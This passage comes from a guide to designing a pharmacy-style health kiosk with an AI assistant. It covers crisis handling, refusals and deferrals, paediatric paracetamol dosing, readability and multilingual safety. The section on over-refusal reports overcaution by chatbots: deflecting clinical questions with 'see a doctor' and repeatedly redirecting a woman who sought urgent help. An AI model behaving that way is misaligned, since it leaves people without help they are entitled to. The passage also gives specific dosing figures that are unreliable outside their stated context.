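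An adult who is not in immediate danger should be the one to decide whether to call anyone. The assistant can give them a helpline number and the address of a local service, and mention that the pharmacist may be able to offer a private room in the morning. If someone is being attacked, or expects to be when they get home, the assistant should offer the emergency number, and a handset if it is safe to speak. If a child discloses abuse, the assistant should try to connect them to a person at once, because a child may not be able to use a list of services.

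Threats to others are hard to judge because people use violent language casually. "I'll kill him if he's late again" is rarely a plan. A threat is more credible if it includes a named target, a weapon or a time, or if the visitor believes someone is controlling their thoughts. The assistant should then stop the ordinary conversation, avoid arguing about any such belief, and offer the emergency number or a crisis service. If the operator has remote staff, the software should alert them, since a person can judge the tone and call the police. An automatic call to the police would be based on a few typed words and could put an unwell visitor at risk.

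There is little evidence on how well chatbots recognise such threats. Only three of the 28 groups of cases in the psychiatric test concerned possible violence towards others. When chatbots missed an emergency of any kind in that test, they often identified that someone was deteriorating or unable to protect themselves, but recommended less urgent care because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. A kiosk's red flags should therefore include severe confusion and an inability to stay safe, as well as explicit threats.

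Many countries and American states require certain professionals to report suspected child abuse, and some require therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. These duties generally fall on people, so a local lawyer would need to determine whether the kiosk's operator has one. An anonymous kiosk has very little to report because it doesn't even have the visitor's name. It can still explain how to make a report, connect the visitor to someone who can take one, and give that person the kiosk's location.

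The duty may arise later, if a pharmacist or another professional reviews the stored conversations and finds that a child has described abuse. By then the disclosure may be a week old, and there may be no way to trace the child. An operator who keeps conversations needs to decide who reads them, how soon, and what that person must do about a disclosure. The kiosk should also tell visitors that no one is reading their messages as they type, so that nobody thinks they have asked a person for help by typing a secret into it.

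## What the assistant must refuse or defer, and what it should still answer

Most visitors to a health kiosk are not in danger. Once the assistant has checked for an emergency, it has to decide how much to tell them. If it sends everyone with a difficult question to a doctor out of caution, a mother who comes at midnight with a feverish child and a bottle of paracetamol still won't know how much to give.

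### Three reasons not to give a full answer

The assistant may have to withhold information because nobody should get it from a kiosk, because the answer depends on an examination or record that the kiosk lacks, or because the evidence is uncertain. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which tests language models on risky medical questions, uses a similar division. It pairs each question with an expected behaviour, such as refusing to give the harmful details, cautioning and redirecting the person, or giving general guidance while acknowledging uncertainty.

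A health kiosk should never issue a prescription, pose as a clinician or help people harm themselves, whoever is asking. The assistant should refuse these requests briefly and withhold only the forbidden part. For example, if a visitor asks for a prescription because her asthma inhaler ran out this evening, the assistant should say it can't prescribe one and ask whether she is short of breath now. If she isn't, it should tell her where she can get an inhaler tonight. In some places, a pharmacist can supply a few days' medicine without a new prescription. If the assistant only refused, she could be left without an inhaler during an attack.

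The assistant should defer to a clinician on diagnoses, whether to stop a prescribed medicine, and what a person's test result means, because these all depend on facts that a clinician can get and the kiosk can't.

When the evidence is uncertain, the assistant should say so rather than defer to a pharmacist, who may not know the answer either. If a visitor asks whether zinc shortens a cold, for example, the assistant should answer that trials disagree and that zinc can cause nausea. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

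Models don't reliably question the material they are given. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with false medical evidence, which often misled them, and a check of 1,600 outputs found no refusals. If an approved page is wrong, the assistant will probably repeat the mistake.

Approved pages can also contradict each other. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that draws on 87 guideline documents, and reports 16 cases of two passages giving conflicting advice. In one case, a field manual advises another dose of emergency contraception after vomiting within three hours, while the World Health Organization's limit is two hours. A model that receives both passages could follow either. The kiosk's clinician should choose between them in advance. Until then, the assistant can tell anyone who vomits within three hours of taking it to ask a pharmacist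 about another dose.

| Request | Reason for holding back | What the visitor should still get |
|---|---|---|
| "Prescribe me antibiotics for my throat." | Nobody should get a prescription from a kiosk | Ways to ease a sore throat, signs that need a clinician, and where one is available |
| "Write me a sick note from a doctor." | The assistant would be posing as a clinician | How to get a real one |
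| "Is this rash shingles?" | Someone has to look at it | What shingles usually looks like, and advice to see someone within a day, because treatment works best early |
| "My thyroid result is 6.1. Do I need tablets?" | The answer depends on other results, symptoms and pregnancy | What the test measures, and advice to ask the clinic that ordered it, sooner if pregnant |
| "Can I stop my antidepressant?" | The answer depends on the medicine and the person's history | A warning that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and whom to ask before changing anything |
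| "Does zinc shorten a cold?" | The evidence is uncertain | A direct answer that includes the disagreement |
| "Is this herbal tea safe in pregnancy?" | The evidence is thin and the pregnancy may have complications | What researchers do and don't know, and a midwife or pharmacist to ask before drinking it |

### What a good deferral contains

Suppose a visitor started a blood pressure tablet on Monday, feels dizzy when he stands up, and asks whether to stop taking it. He has no red flags. The assistant could reply:

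> Some blood pressure tablets can make people dizzy when they stand up, especially in the first few days. I can't tell whether yours is the cause, or whether it is safe for you to stop. The pharmacist here can check from 8 am. Please ask before you take your next tablet. If it is due before 8 am, call the night nurse line with the handset. Call an ambulance if you faint, have chest pain or have trouble speaking.

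This reply gives the general facts, what remains unknown, who can settle it, how soon, and what would make it urgent.

Chatbots easily answer without asking for information they need. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewing chatbot replies could mark an answer as missing critical questions. One example was a reply about "period bleeding" that assumed the patient was young and still menstruating. Bleeding after menopause can be a sign of cancer, so an assistant that hasn't asked about menopause should at least tell the visitor that the answer would be different if they have been through it.

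A deferral has to cover what the visitor should do in the meantime. If a man's next tablet is due at seven and the pharmacist arrives at eight, "ask your pharmacist" leaves him to decide alone whether to take it. The operator needs to find these gaps when writing the deferrals, because the model may not have the opening hours or detect the problem.

A doctor can ask a patient to come back if the symptoms get worse. Amelung and colleagues point out that a language model has to refer the person to other help instead. A kiosk assistant must therefore tell the person which warning signs to watch for and name a service that is open.

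"Consult a doctor" contains only one of the five parts, and it's vague about that one. An operator could test replies with a question from the scoring guide in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026): does the reply redirect the user to a professional without any substantive answer? The guide also penalises safety warnings the user didn't request. The operator should drop that rule, or at least exempt mentions of warning signs, because a visitor rarely thinks to ask when dizziness becomes an emergency.

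### The mother's paracetamol question

The assistant could respond to the mother by repeating the label, calculating a dose from her child's weight, or passing her to a pharmacist.

Repeating the label means the model does no arithmetic, and it is probably safer legally. The main danger is that she has a different bottle. In Britain, paracetamol syrup for younger children usually contains 120 mg in 5 ml, and the label gives 7.5 ml (180 mg) for a child aged two or three. The syrup for older children contains 250 mg in 5 ml, so 7.5 ml of it would give her child 375 mg, about twice as much. Age bands also work poorly for unusually small children. For a three-year-old who weighs only 10 kg, 180 mg is 18 mg per kilogram, and clinicians commonly aim for about 15.

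Calculating by weight fixes the problem with small children but adds several steps that can go wrong. A child of 12 kg needs 180 mg at 15 mg per kilogram, or 7.5 ml of the weaker syrup. If the mother enters 26 pounds and the software treats it as 26 kg, the dose becomes 390 mg, or more than 16 ml. Software could reject 26 kg as implausible for a three-year-old, but the mother may also be guessing the weight, and the model could make a mistake converting milligrams to millilitres.

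Models can make large dosing errors. In Ren's tests, one small model gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper proposes testing skills such as weight-based dosing, unit conversions and implausible values. For most children, a weight-based calculation would give roughly the dose already on the label.

A pharmacist would handle the unusual cases best, but the one here is asleep. A referral with no other advice might lead the mother to guess, or to take a comfortable child to an emergency department. Waiting is less risky than she may think, because paracetamol eases the discomfort of a fever without treating its cause. A child who is drinking and fairly content may not need any.

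The assistant should show her the label's instructions for her child's age and her bottle, and pass her to a pharmacist or nurse line if anything doesn't fit. It should first ask the child's age and check for red flags. It should then ask for the strength on the bottle, whether the child has had any paracetamol in the past 24 hours (including in cold remedies), and whether the child is very small for their age or has a liver problem. Ordinary software should use the answers to select the row from the approved table, so that the model never generates the dose.

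If the child is three, had one dose five hours ago and has no red flags, the screen could show:

> For syrup marked "120 mg in 5 ml", the label gives 7.5 ml for children aged 2 and 3. Leave at least 4 hours between doses and give no more than 4 doses in 24 hours. Do not use this amount if your bottle has a different strength. Call an ambulance if your child is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe, or has a rash that does not fade when you press a glass on it.

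If the bottle is at home and she can't remember the strength, the assistant shouldn't give a dose in millilitres. She can read the right amount from the bottle, and the assistant can remind her to check when the child last had some. The operator also has to use the local label. American syrup usually contains 160 mg in 5 ml, and its label tells parents of children under two to ask a doctor.

### UpDoc and its fixed insulin protocol

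UpDoc also keeps the dose calculation separate from the conversation. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 as a prescription-only app for adults with type 2 diabetes (K253281; FDA, 2025). The company announced the clearance in June 2026 and called the app the first such software to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

All of UpDoc's insulin dosing follows a fixed protocol. The patient's clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, chat or keypad, and software computes the next instruction "based solely" on the clinician's protocol. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, no adjustment can raise or lower the dose by more than 20%. The company may make some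 changes without a new application, as long as they preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

A spokesperson for the US health department nevertheless told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. The most likely explanation is that the clearance documents never mention a language model. They classify UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and describe voice and chat as ways to enter data. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggested at the time of the announcement that the company might instead be referring to a newer version with its own clearance. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

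The clearance is weak evidence of safety, because the company ran only software, security and usability tests for it, not clinical ones. But UpDoc's division of work suits the paracetamol question, with the approved table replacing the clinician's protocol. As Innolitics points out, the main risk is then that the model will pass on the wrong facts, rather than invent a dose. If the mother types "he had some at six", the model might record the child's age as six, but she could catch the mistake when the assistant reads the facts back to her.

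UpDoc also locks when a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A kiosk could do the same with its dosing table, but it would need a good list of harmless symptoms. Otherwise it would refer every feverish child with a runny nose.

### How often chatbots hold back too much

Estimates of over-refusal depend heavily on what researchers count as a refusal. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to several models in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu. These figures count only replies that explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so they are a poor measure of how often models politely send people elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health,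 also counts replies that redirect the user to a different topic.

Redirection can be frustrating even when each reply looks reasonable. Amelung and colleagues reproduce more of the conversation in which a participant asked for urgent medical help and the model declined. When she said it wasn't an immediate emergency, the model suggested booking an appointment or looking for trusted resources online. It discussed possible causes only after she said she was a new mother, exhausted and easily out of breath, and it began with angina and heart attack. She added that she had almost fainted that day and later asked whether her situation was urgent. The model replied that answering would require fully understanding her symptoms and history, and advised her to seek prompt advice if she felt she was getting worse.

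The two experts who rated the conversations noted that patients could find such repeated redirection unwelcoming or even hostile. The woman asking also had to persist to learn anything, and a kiosk visitor with people waiting behind them might give up after the first reply. The study can't show how common such exchanges are, because the researchers picked the longest conversations.

Ren reduced how often an assistant deflected clinical questions by rewriting its system prompt. The assistant runs a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, on an Android device, and Ren tested it on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. With the original prompt, it deflected 32.7% of the questions with replies such as "see a doctor". In the new prompt, Ren told it to treat any clinical question as within its scope, to give concrete first steps before advising a referral, and to name standard medicines and doses. Deflection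 fell to 3.2%, and the share of an expert's key facts included in the answers rose from 13.9% to 27.9%.

The share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, or about nine more in a set of 312 cases, while deflections fell by about 92. A language model scored the answers, and Ren has not yet tested the assistant with midwives at work.

A kiosk operator shouldn't copy this prompt, because it tells the model that the user is a clinician. A nurse-midwife can check a suspicious dose against her training, but a mother at the kiosk would probably measure it out. The instruction to give useful information before a referral does suit the public, as long as the information is general and the assistant has already checked for an emergency.

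The effect of the prompt also depended on the model. Another small model, Gemma 3n, already rarely deflected, and the new prompt increased its dangerous answers from 4 to 11. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B, given the new prompt and a further instruction to follow the steps of a consultation, covered 55.3% of the key facts, up from 29.5%, and its potentially harmful answers fell from 8.3% to 4.2%. An operator who makes a weak model more forthcoming may get more wrong answers, so it's better to choose a capable model first and then adjust the prompt.

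### Writing answers or selecting approved ones

An operator could avoid invented advice by not letting the model write medical answers. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for people awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. It compares each message with questions that specialists have prepared, about 4,000 for extractions and 1,600 for gastroscopy. If one is similar enough, the system returns the approved answer word for word. Otherwise it treats the message as small talk, and a small language model replies.

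The system correctly sorted 98.3% of 400 test messages into medical questions and small talk, but the researchers didn't measure how often it chose the right answer. Language models wrote the test messages in grammatical standard Japanese, so the messages were tidier than what a worried visitor would type.

Three of the seven errors were medical questions that the system misclassified as small talk. One was about what to do for numbness in the tongue or lips, which can follow a dental injection but can also be a sign of an allergic reaction or a stroke. When a kiosk system can't match a message to anything, the assistant should therefore check for red flags and defer, and never respond with small talk.

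A fixed set of answers can't cover every combination of facts. It might include one answer on hay fever tablets and another on heart medicines, but none for a visitor who takes both. It also handles follow-up questions poorly, because a question like "what about at night?" depends on the previous message. And it can return an accurate answer to the wrong question, which a visitor may trust more because a clinician approved it.

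Many developers choose a middle course and let the model write its answer from approved pages. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested one such system, built for clinicians, on 30 questions about diabetes. It answered 19 fully correctly, 10 with minor gaps and one incorrectly. The reported accuracy of 96% counts the answers with minor gaps as correct, and 30 questions are too few to show how often the system would make a rare but serious mistake.

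Approved pages don't guarantee a faithful answer either. When Ren gave the Zanzibar model the right passages for 2,989 questions, 3.3% of its answers under the new prompt contradicted them or added unsupported claims. The much larger Qwen model had a similar rate, 3.7%. The search can also fail, depending on how a question is worded. For a question about "severe nausea" in pregnancy, it returned a page of treatments, and the assistant gave a specific answer. When the same question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition, and the answer was vague. On average, the assistant covered slightly more of the key facts without its library than with it. Ren kept the library because it lets a midwife check where an answer came from. A kiosk visitor is less able to check, but the operator's clinician can use the same links to find and correct bad answers.

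The kiosk should probably combine these designs according to how much harm an error could do. Doses and advice about stopping a medicine should come from fixed, approved text, as emergency instructions do. The model can explain general facts in its own words from approved pages, because a slightly incomplete account of how antihistamines work is unlikely to hurt anyone. This combination may also have a legal advantage. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), an analysis of patient chatbots under EU law, lists how a chatbot generates its answers and how directly they guide treatment among the design choices that affect whether it is a medical device.

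All of these designs need to recognise when the library has no suitable answer, which is still difficult. Ren tried using the search software's similarity score for this, but it ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strictest cut-off Ren tried discarded about three-quarters of the best passages, and most of those it kept were still not specific enough.

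Before showing a fixed answer, the kiosk can display the question the answer was written for, such as "Can I take a hay fever tablet with heart medicine?", with buttons for "Yes, that's my question" and "No". If the visitor presses "No", the assistant can let her rephrase her question once and then defer.

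## How to word answers so that visitors understand and act on them

To follow the paracetamol label at 11 pm, the mother has to remember when her child last had a dose, add four hours across midnight and count the day's doses. She may get this wrong even if the assistant quotes the label correctly, just as people in the Oxford trial often misread or overlooked good advice from a chatbot.

### How many people struggle with health information

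In 2003, the American government tested adults' health literacy, meaning their ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions. Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues (2006) report in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* that 14% of adults were at the lowest of four levels and 22% at the second lowest. The US health department (HHS, 2008) says these 77 million people would have difficulty with tasks such as following the directions on a prescription label. Older people did worse, with 29% of those aged 65 and over at the lowest level (*Percent of adults in each health literacy level*).

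Those figures are more than twenty years old, but newer surveys of general skills aren't reassuring. In 2023, 31% of adults across the participating OECD countries, most of them wealthy, had low literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* The share was 24% in England and 37% in the United States. Adults at this level typically struggle to find one stated fact in a short text or to calculate with whole numbers and common measures, and following a dosing label requires both skills.

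Between 2019 and 2021, Pelikan, Straßmayr and colleagues asked 42,445 adults in 17 countries how hard they found various health tasks (*Executive Summary of the International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations*, 2022). They classed 13% as having inadequate health literacy and 33% as having problematic health literacy. The combined share ranged from 25% to 72% between countries. FREE Policy Briefs reported a 2026 Latvian survey in which only about 24% of people reached a sufficient level.

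Self-ratings probably understate the problem, since someone who misreads a label without noticing will rate the task as easy. But they show which tasks people find hardest. Only 8% of the European respondents had difficulty acting on advice from a doctor or pharmacist, while 42% had difficulty judging the advantages and disadvantages of different treatments. Visitors will therefore find a clear next step easier to use than a balanced list of options. People in poor health also scored well below average, and they have more reason than most to use a health kiosk.

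### Writing simply for everyone

Health literacy specialists have a policy called "universal precautions": assume that anyone may have trouble understanding, and explain things simply to everybody. They borrowed the name from a similar rule in hospitals, where staff handle every patient's blood as if it could carry an infection because they can't tell whose does.

Using plain language with every visitor is more important at a kiosk than in a clinic, because the assistant can't see when someone looks confused. Asking visitors about their education would embarrass some of them and wouldn't show how well they'll understand an answer, because understanding also depends on the situation. HHS gives the example of people who are scared or confused after a diagnosis of serious illness, and a retired teacher with a tight chest may likewise read no better at that moment than someone who left school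 at 14.

Some evidence suggests that plain wording helps well-educated visitors too. In the randomised trial *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, more than 80% of the 803 participants had a university degree, and those who read the simplified report understood it better than those who read the original. Plain wording could still annoy some well-educated visitors or leave out detail they want, so a "More detail" button can offer the longer version to anyone who wants it.

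### What a readability score measures

Health organisations usually set a target in school years. The English guidance that *Understanding the small print* cites recommends writing for an average 11-year-old, and American guidance commonly recommends sixth grade, which is about the same age. The best-known way to check is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the year of American schooling a reader needs:

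grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a visitor asks whether she can drive after taking a hay fever tablet. A model might write:

> Antihistamines can make you sleepy, especially with alcohol or other medicines that make you sleepy. You should avoid driving or using machinery until you know how the medicine affects you.

A plainer version could be:

> Do not drive or use machines until you know how this tablet affects you. It can make you sleepy. Alcohol and some other medicines can make this worse.

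| | First version | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 28 | 28 |
| Sentences | 2 | 3 |
| Syllables | 62 | 38 |
| Words per sentence | 14 | 9.33 |
| Syllables per word | 2.214 | 1.357 |
| Calculation | 5.46 + 26.13 − 15.59 | 3.64 + 16.01 − 15.59 |
| Grade | 16.0 | 4.1 |

According to the formula, a reader needs a university education to understand the first version and about four years of school to understand the second. Both have 28 words. Shorter sentences account for less than two grades of the twelve-grade difference, and shorter words account for the rest.

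The formula measures only length, so it can't detect a bad instruction. "Give one spoon now" has four words of one syllable each and scores −2.2, which is below any school grade. But the visitor could use the wrong spoon, and a tablespoon holds three times as much as a teaspoon. The plainer version of the driving answer could also mislead a visitor, who might take her first tablet, feel fine for ten minutes and drive off, believing she now knows how it affects her. A clinician might prefer to tell her how many hours to wait.

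The formula also penalises words that visitors need. "Paracetamol" has five syllables, so replacing it with "it" improves the score but makes the sentence less clear. Scores also vary with the method. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* found that two readability calculators ranked the same chatbots differently. An operator can use one calculator consistently to catch answers that are obviously too hard, but a low reading grade is not enough to approve an answer.

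### Plainer wording and lost warnings

Chatbots still write well above the recommended reading level unless asked to write more simply. For *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), Ying, Zeng and colleagues entered 11 common searches about a wrist injury into ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity on 3 August 2026. None of the 44 answers met the sixth-grade standard on any of six readability measures, and their median length was 262 words. Human writers also do poorly. *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication* cites a review of 2,585 patient education pieces in medical journals, and only 2.1% of them met that standard.

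When asked for simpler text, some models write above the requested reading level and others write below it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, asked 25 models, all older than today's, to answer 533 patients' questions at a sixth-grade reading level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers averaged between grade 7.7 and grade 9.4, depending on the type of question, while GPT-4.1's averaged below grade 5 for all four types. The researchers then trained three small models to write more simply, and the answers often lost content. One answer about cholesterol medicines named only statins and covered the other types in one vague sentence.

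Missing content is especially worrying when it includes a warning. Basharat, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and low back pain*, put 25 questions to GPT-4.5 under six sets of instructions, and three clinicians graded the answers. Only asking for fourth-grade language reliably produced easy text, but those answers were significantly less accurate than the ones given without special instructions. Most errors in the study were omissions, typically of key safety points or parts of the explanation.

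This comparison is flawed, however, because the fourth-grade prompt began "I am a 4th grader". GPT-4.5 may have left things out partly because it was responding as if to a child; one reply suggested that the user had "played too hard". A kiosk's system prompt should therefore ask for plain language suited to adults, and not describe the visitor as a schoolchild.

In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) found that medical text can be made plainer without losing clinically relevant facts. They told ChatGPT 4.0 to simplify five German medical documents while keeping all such facts, and ran each request ten times. No item on their checklist was missing from the results. Readers of the simplified MRI report answered 80% of questions about it correctly, compared with 54% for the original. The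 sample was small, and the model had a complete document to work from, which made the task easier than answering a question from scratch.

Visitors may still misunderstand simplified text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), 4,563 adults read either original passages on six subjects or versions simplified by a Google system. Simplification raised the share of correct answers by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers, but only from 44.3% to 48.2% overall.

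Newer chatbots still omit information, some much more often than others. In August 2026, *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* tested answers about a childhood disease of the blood vessels. The reviewers found no invented facts, but 16 answers lacked clinically relevant information. Eleven came from Doubao, five from DeepSeek and none from ChatGPT.

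The kiosk's library consists of complete, approved pages, so the operator can simplify them in advance, as Stephan and colleagues did. For each page, a clinician should first list the facts that every version must keep. The driving answer has five, covering sleepiness, driving, machines, alcohol and other medicines. "This tablet can make you sleepy, so don't drive" would get an excellent readability score but omit the facts about machines, alcohol and other medicines. The same list can help the output filter check what the model writes during a session.

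Then people who resemble the kiosk's visitors should try to use the text, and the operator should rewrite whatever they get wrong. *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* concludes that user testing has the strongest evidence of any method for improving guidelines, including evidence of fewer medication errors. Those guidelines were for health professionals, but there is no obvious reason why text for the public would need less testing.

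### The action first, and few of them

An answer should begin with what the visitor should do, because some visitors will read only the first line. The explanation can follow.

Three instructions is a sensible limit for one screen. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* reports that clinicians and patients agreed on four essential parts of the instructions people take home from an emergency department: the diagnosis, how to look after themselves, what follow-up they need, and when to come back. A kiosk can't give a diagnosis, so only the other three apply. However, nobody seems to have tested how many instructions a kiosk visitor can remember on the way home.

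Take the earlier reply to the man whose new blood pressure tablet makes him dizzy, which covered tablets due both before and after the pharmacist arrives at 8 am. It is simpler to ask him when his next tablet is due and show only the part that applies. If he answers 7 am, the screen could read:

> **Call the night nurse line before you take your 7 am tablet.** Use the handset here. Call an ambulance if you faint, have chest pain or have trouble speaking. Some blood pressure tablets make people dizzy in the first few days. I can't tell whether yours is the cause.

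One question has removed a condition that he would otherwise have had to remember and apply half asleep.

A kiosk should display times prominently, beside the actions they belong to, and write "today at 8 am" rather than "when the pharmacy opens". In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, readers of the AI-written letter had a median comprehension score of 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for the traditional letter. The date of the follow-up appointment was the only item they didn't understand significantly better.

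### Numbers for risk

"This tablet has a 10% chance of causing sleepiness" leaves the visitor to guess what the 10% refers to. She might think it means one tablet in ten, or sleepiness for a tenth of the day. "Of every 100 people who take this tablet, 10 get sleepy" is harder to misread. Words without numbers, such as "common", are worse than either. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1 and 10 people in 100, but many readers would guess a much higher figure.

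Counts of people are most useful when someone has to combine several figures. Suppose that 20% of a kiosk's visitors have high blood pressure, and its cuff gives a high reading to 80% of them and to 15% of everyone else. Few people could work out from those percentages how likely a visitor with a high reading is to have high blood pressure.

Natural frequencies present the same information as counts from one starting group. Of 1,000 visitors, 200 have high blood pressure, and 160 of those get a high reading. Of the other 800, 120 get a high reading too. That makes 280 high readings, of which 120, or about 4 in 10, are false alarms. These numbers are invented, but with real ones the screen could show:

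> Have your blood pressure checked again this week. About 4 in every 10 people with a first reading like yours do not have high blood pressure.

Experiments disagree about whether people understand a single risk better as a count or a percentage, so that choice matters less than keeping the bottom number the same when comparing two risks. A hurried reader may think that 1 in 200 is more than 1 in 25, but is less likely to mix up 5 in 1,000 and 40 in 1,000. The assistant should also avoid saying "doubles your risk" unless it gives the starting figure, since a doubled risk may still be only 2 in 10,000.

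### Checking understanding with one question

Most people answer yes when someone asks whether they understand. In teach-back, a clinician instead asks the patient to say in their own words what they will do, and explains again in a different way if the answer is wrong. The clinician presents the request as a test of the explanation rather than of the patient.

Trials in hospitals and clinics have mostly found that patients know or remember more after teach-back. Many of these trials were small, and the evidence that teach-back improves later outcomes, such as returns to hospital, is less consistent. The trials also relied on a person who could listen and respond, so they are a reason to try teach-back at a kiosk but can't show that it works there.

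An assistant could check understanding with a single question that visitors answer by pressing a button. Typed answers would be closer to teach-back, but Guidroz and colleagues found in pilot studies that many participants' free-text answers were too brief to show what they had understood. A visitor standing in a doorway is unlikely to type more.

If the mother is about to give her child a dose at 11 pm, the assistant could ask:

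> I want to check that I explained this clearly. What is the earliest time your child could have more paracetamol?
>
> 1 am / 3 am / When the fever comes back

The wrong choices should be mistakes people really make. Waiting for the fever to return, for instance, is a natural plan that could lead to a second dose too soon. If she chooses it, the assistant can show "Wait until 3 am, even if the fever comes back before then" and ask once more. After a second wrong answer, it should offer the nurse line.

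Buttons are easier than real teach-back, because she only has to recognise the right answer, and a guess will be right one time in three. They still catch some misunderstandings before she leaves. The operator can also count the wrong answers without knowing who gave them. If a third of visitors choose "When the fever comes back", the explanation needs rewriting.

The assistant should ask this question only about advice that could do harm if misunderstood, such as doses, timing and warning signs. It must never ask the question before an emergency call.

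### Other languages

Some visitors read well, but not in the kiosk's language. In the OECD's survey, 1.7% of respondents could complete only a short interview in their own language, and 31% of this group had a qualification beyond secondary school. An unattended kiosk can't pass such visitors to staff the way the Glasgow hospital does. Language models will reply in almost any language, but the quality and safety of those replies vary.

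In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. They wrote safe and unsafe requests set in each language's home country, had native speakers check them, and compared each model's replies with those it gave to the same requests in English. Another language model scored the replies out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
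|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best model was nearly as safe in the African languages as in English, although the judge was a related OpenAI model and may have favoured it. Small models, which an operator might choose because they can run inside the kiosk, did much worse. The test was not about health, so it doesn't measure whether a model would recognise a stroke that someone describes in Hausa.

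Azime and colleagues also found many cases of "incidental non-assistance", in which the model failed to give harmful help only because its reply was garbled or incomplete. A test that only checks whether the model helped with a dangerous request would count such a reply as a success. At a kiosk, someone asking about an overdose could get a similarly unreadable reply.

The filters around the model may fail too. Nearly half of the specialised safety filters scored 53.1% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages. Some mostly missed harmful requests, while others mostly flagged harmless ones. An input filter that reliably catches suicidal statements in English could therefore miss them in another language, or interrupt visitors who only want the opening hours.

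An operator could instead translate the visitor's question into English, answer it, and translate the reply back. This lets the model work in its strongest language but adds two chances for error. In earlier tests of Google Translate on hospital instructions, accuracy depended heavily on the language, with Spanish among the best. Even in Spanish, a half-translated "take once a day" could lead to a serious overdose, because "once" is the Spanish word for eleven.

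Operators should test translations on whole instructions rather than single phrases. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* did this with instructions of 65 to 109 words, adapted from real ones, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. A kiosk operator could do the same with its own emergency screens, dosing tables and deferrals, and have a clinician who speaks the language look for changes in meaning. The Flesch-Kincaid formula can't be used to check the translations, because its constants apply only to English.

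Until a language has passed such a test, covering the red-flag filter as well as the answers, the assistant should not compose health advice in it. It should recognise the language and show a fixed message that a qualified translator has prepared:

> This kiosk cannot safely answer health questions in your language. If someone may be in danger, press the red button now. For other questions, pick up the handset to speak with an interpreter and a nurse.

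The operator has to arrange an interpreter before offering one. The assistant can also show human-translated health pages, if the library has any, and let the visitor continue in a tested language if they prefer. If the filter or the model detects a possible emergency in an untested language, the emergency screen should still appear. It should be in that language if a translation exists, and otherwise show a picture of the red button.

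## How people use kiosks and what a shared public screen requires

A plainly worded answer helps only people who stop at the kiosk, can reach the screen and don't give up at the second question. Researchers have studied health kiosks since 1989, when Glasgow tried one called Healthpoint. Nearly all of the kiosks studied had fixed menus, so some of what follows is inference about how people would use a language model in the same setting.

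### What usability studies have measured

Only 27 of the 134 studies that Maramba and colleagues reviewed evaluated usability. Thirteen of the 27 used questionnaires, but only three studies used a validated one, which would allow a fair comparison between kiosks. Others relied on interviews, observation, or asking people to think aloud as they worked. Four measured how many people finished, and two counted errors. Users found the kiosk easy to use in 16 of the 27 studies, but questionnaires may miss the people who had the most trouble, because those who give up halfway rarely stay to fill one in.

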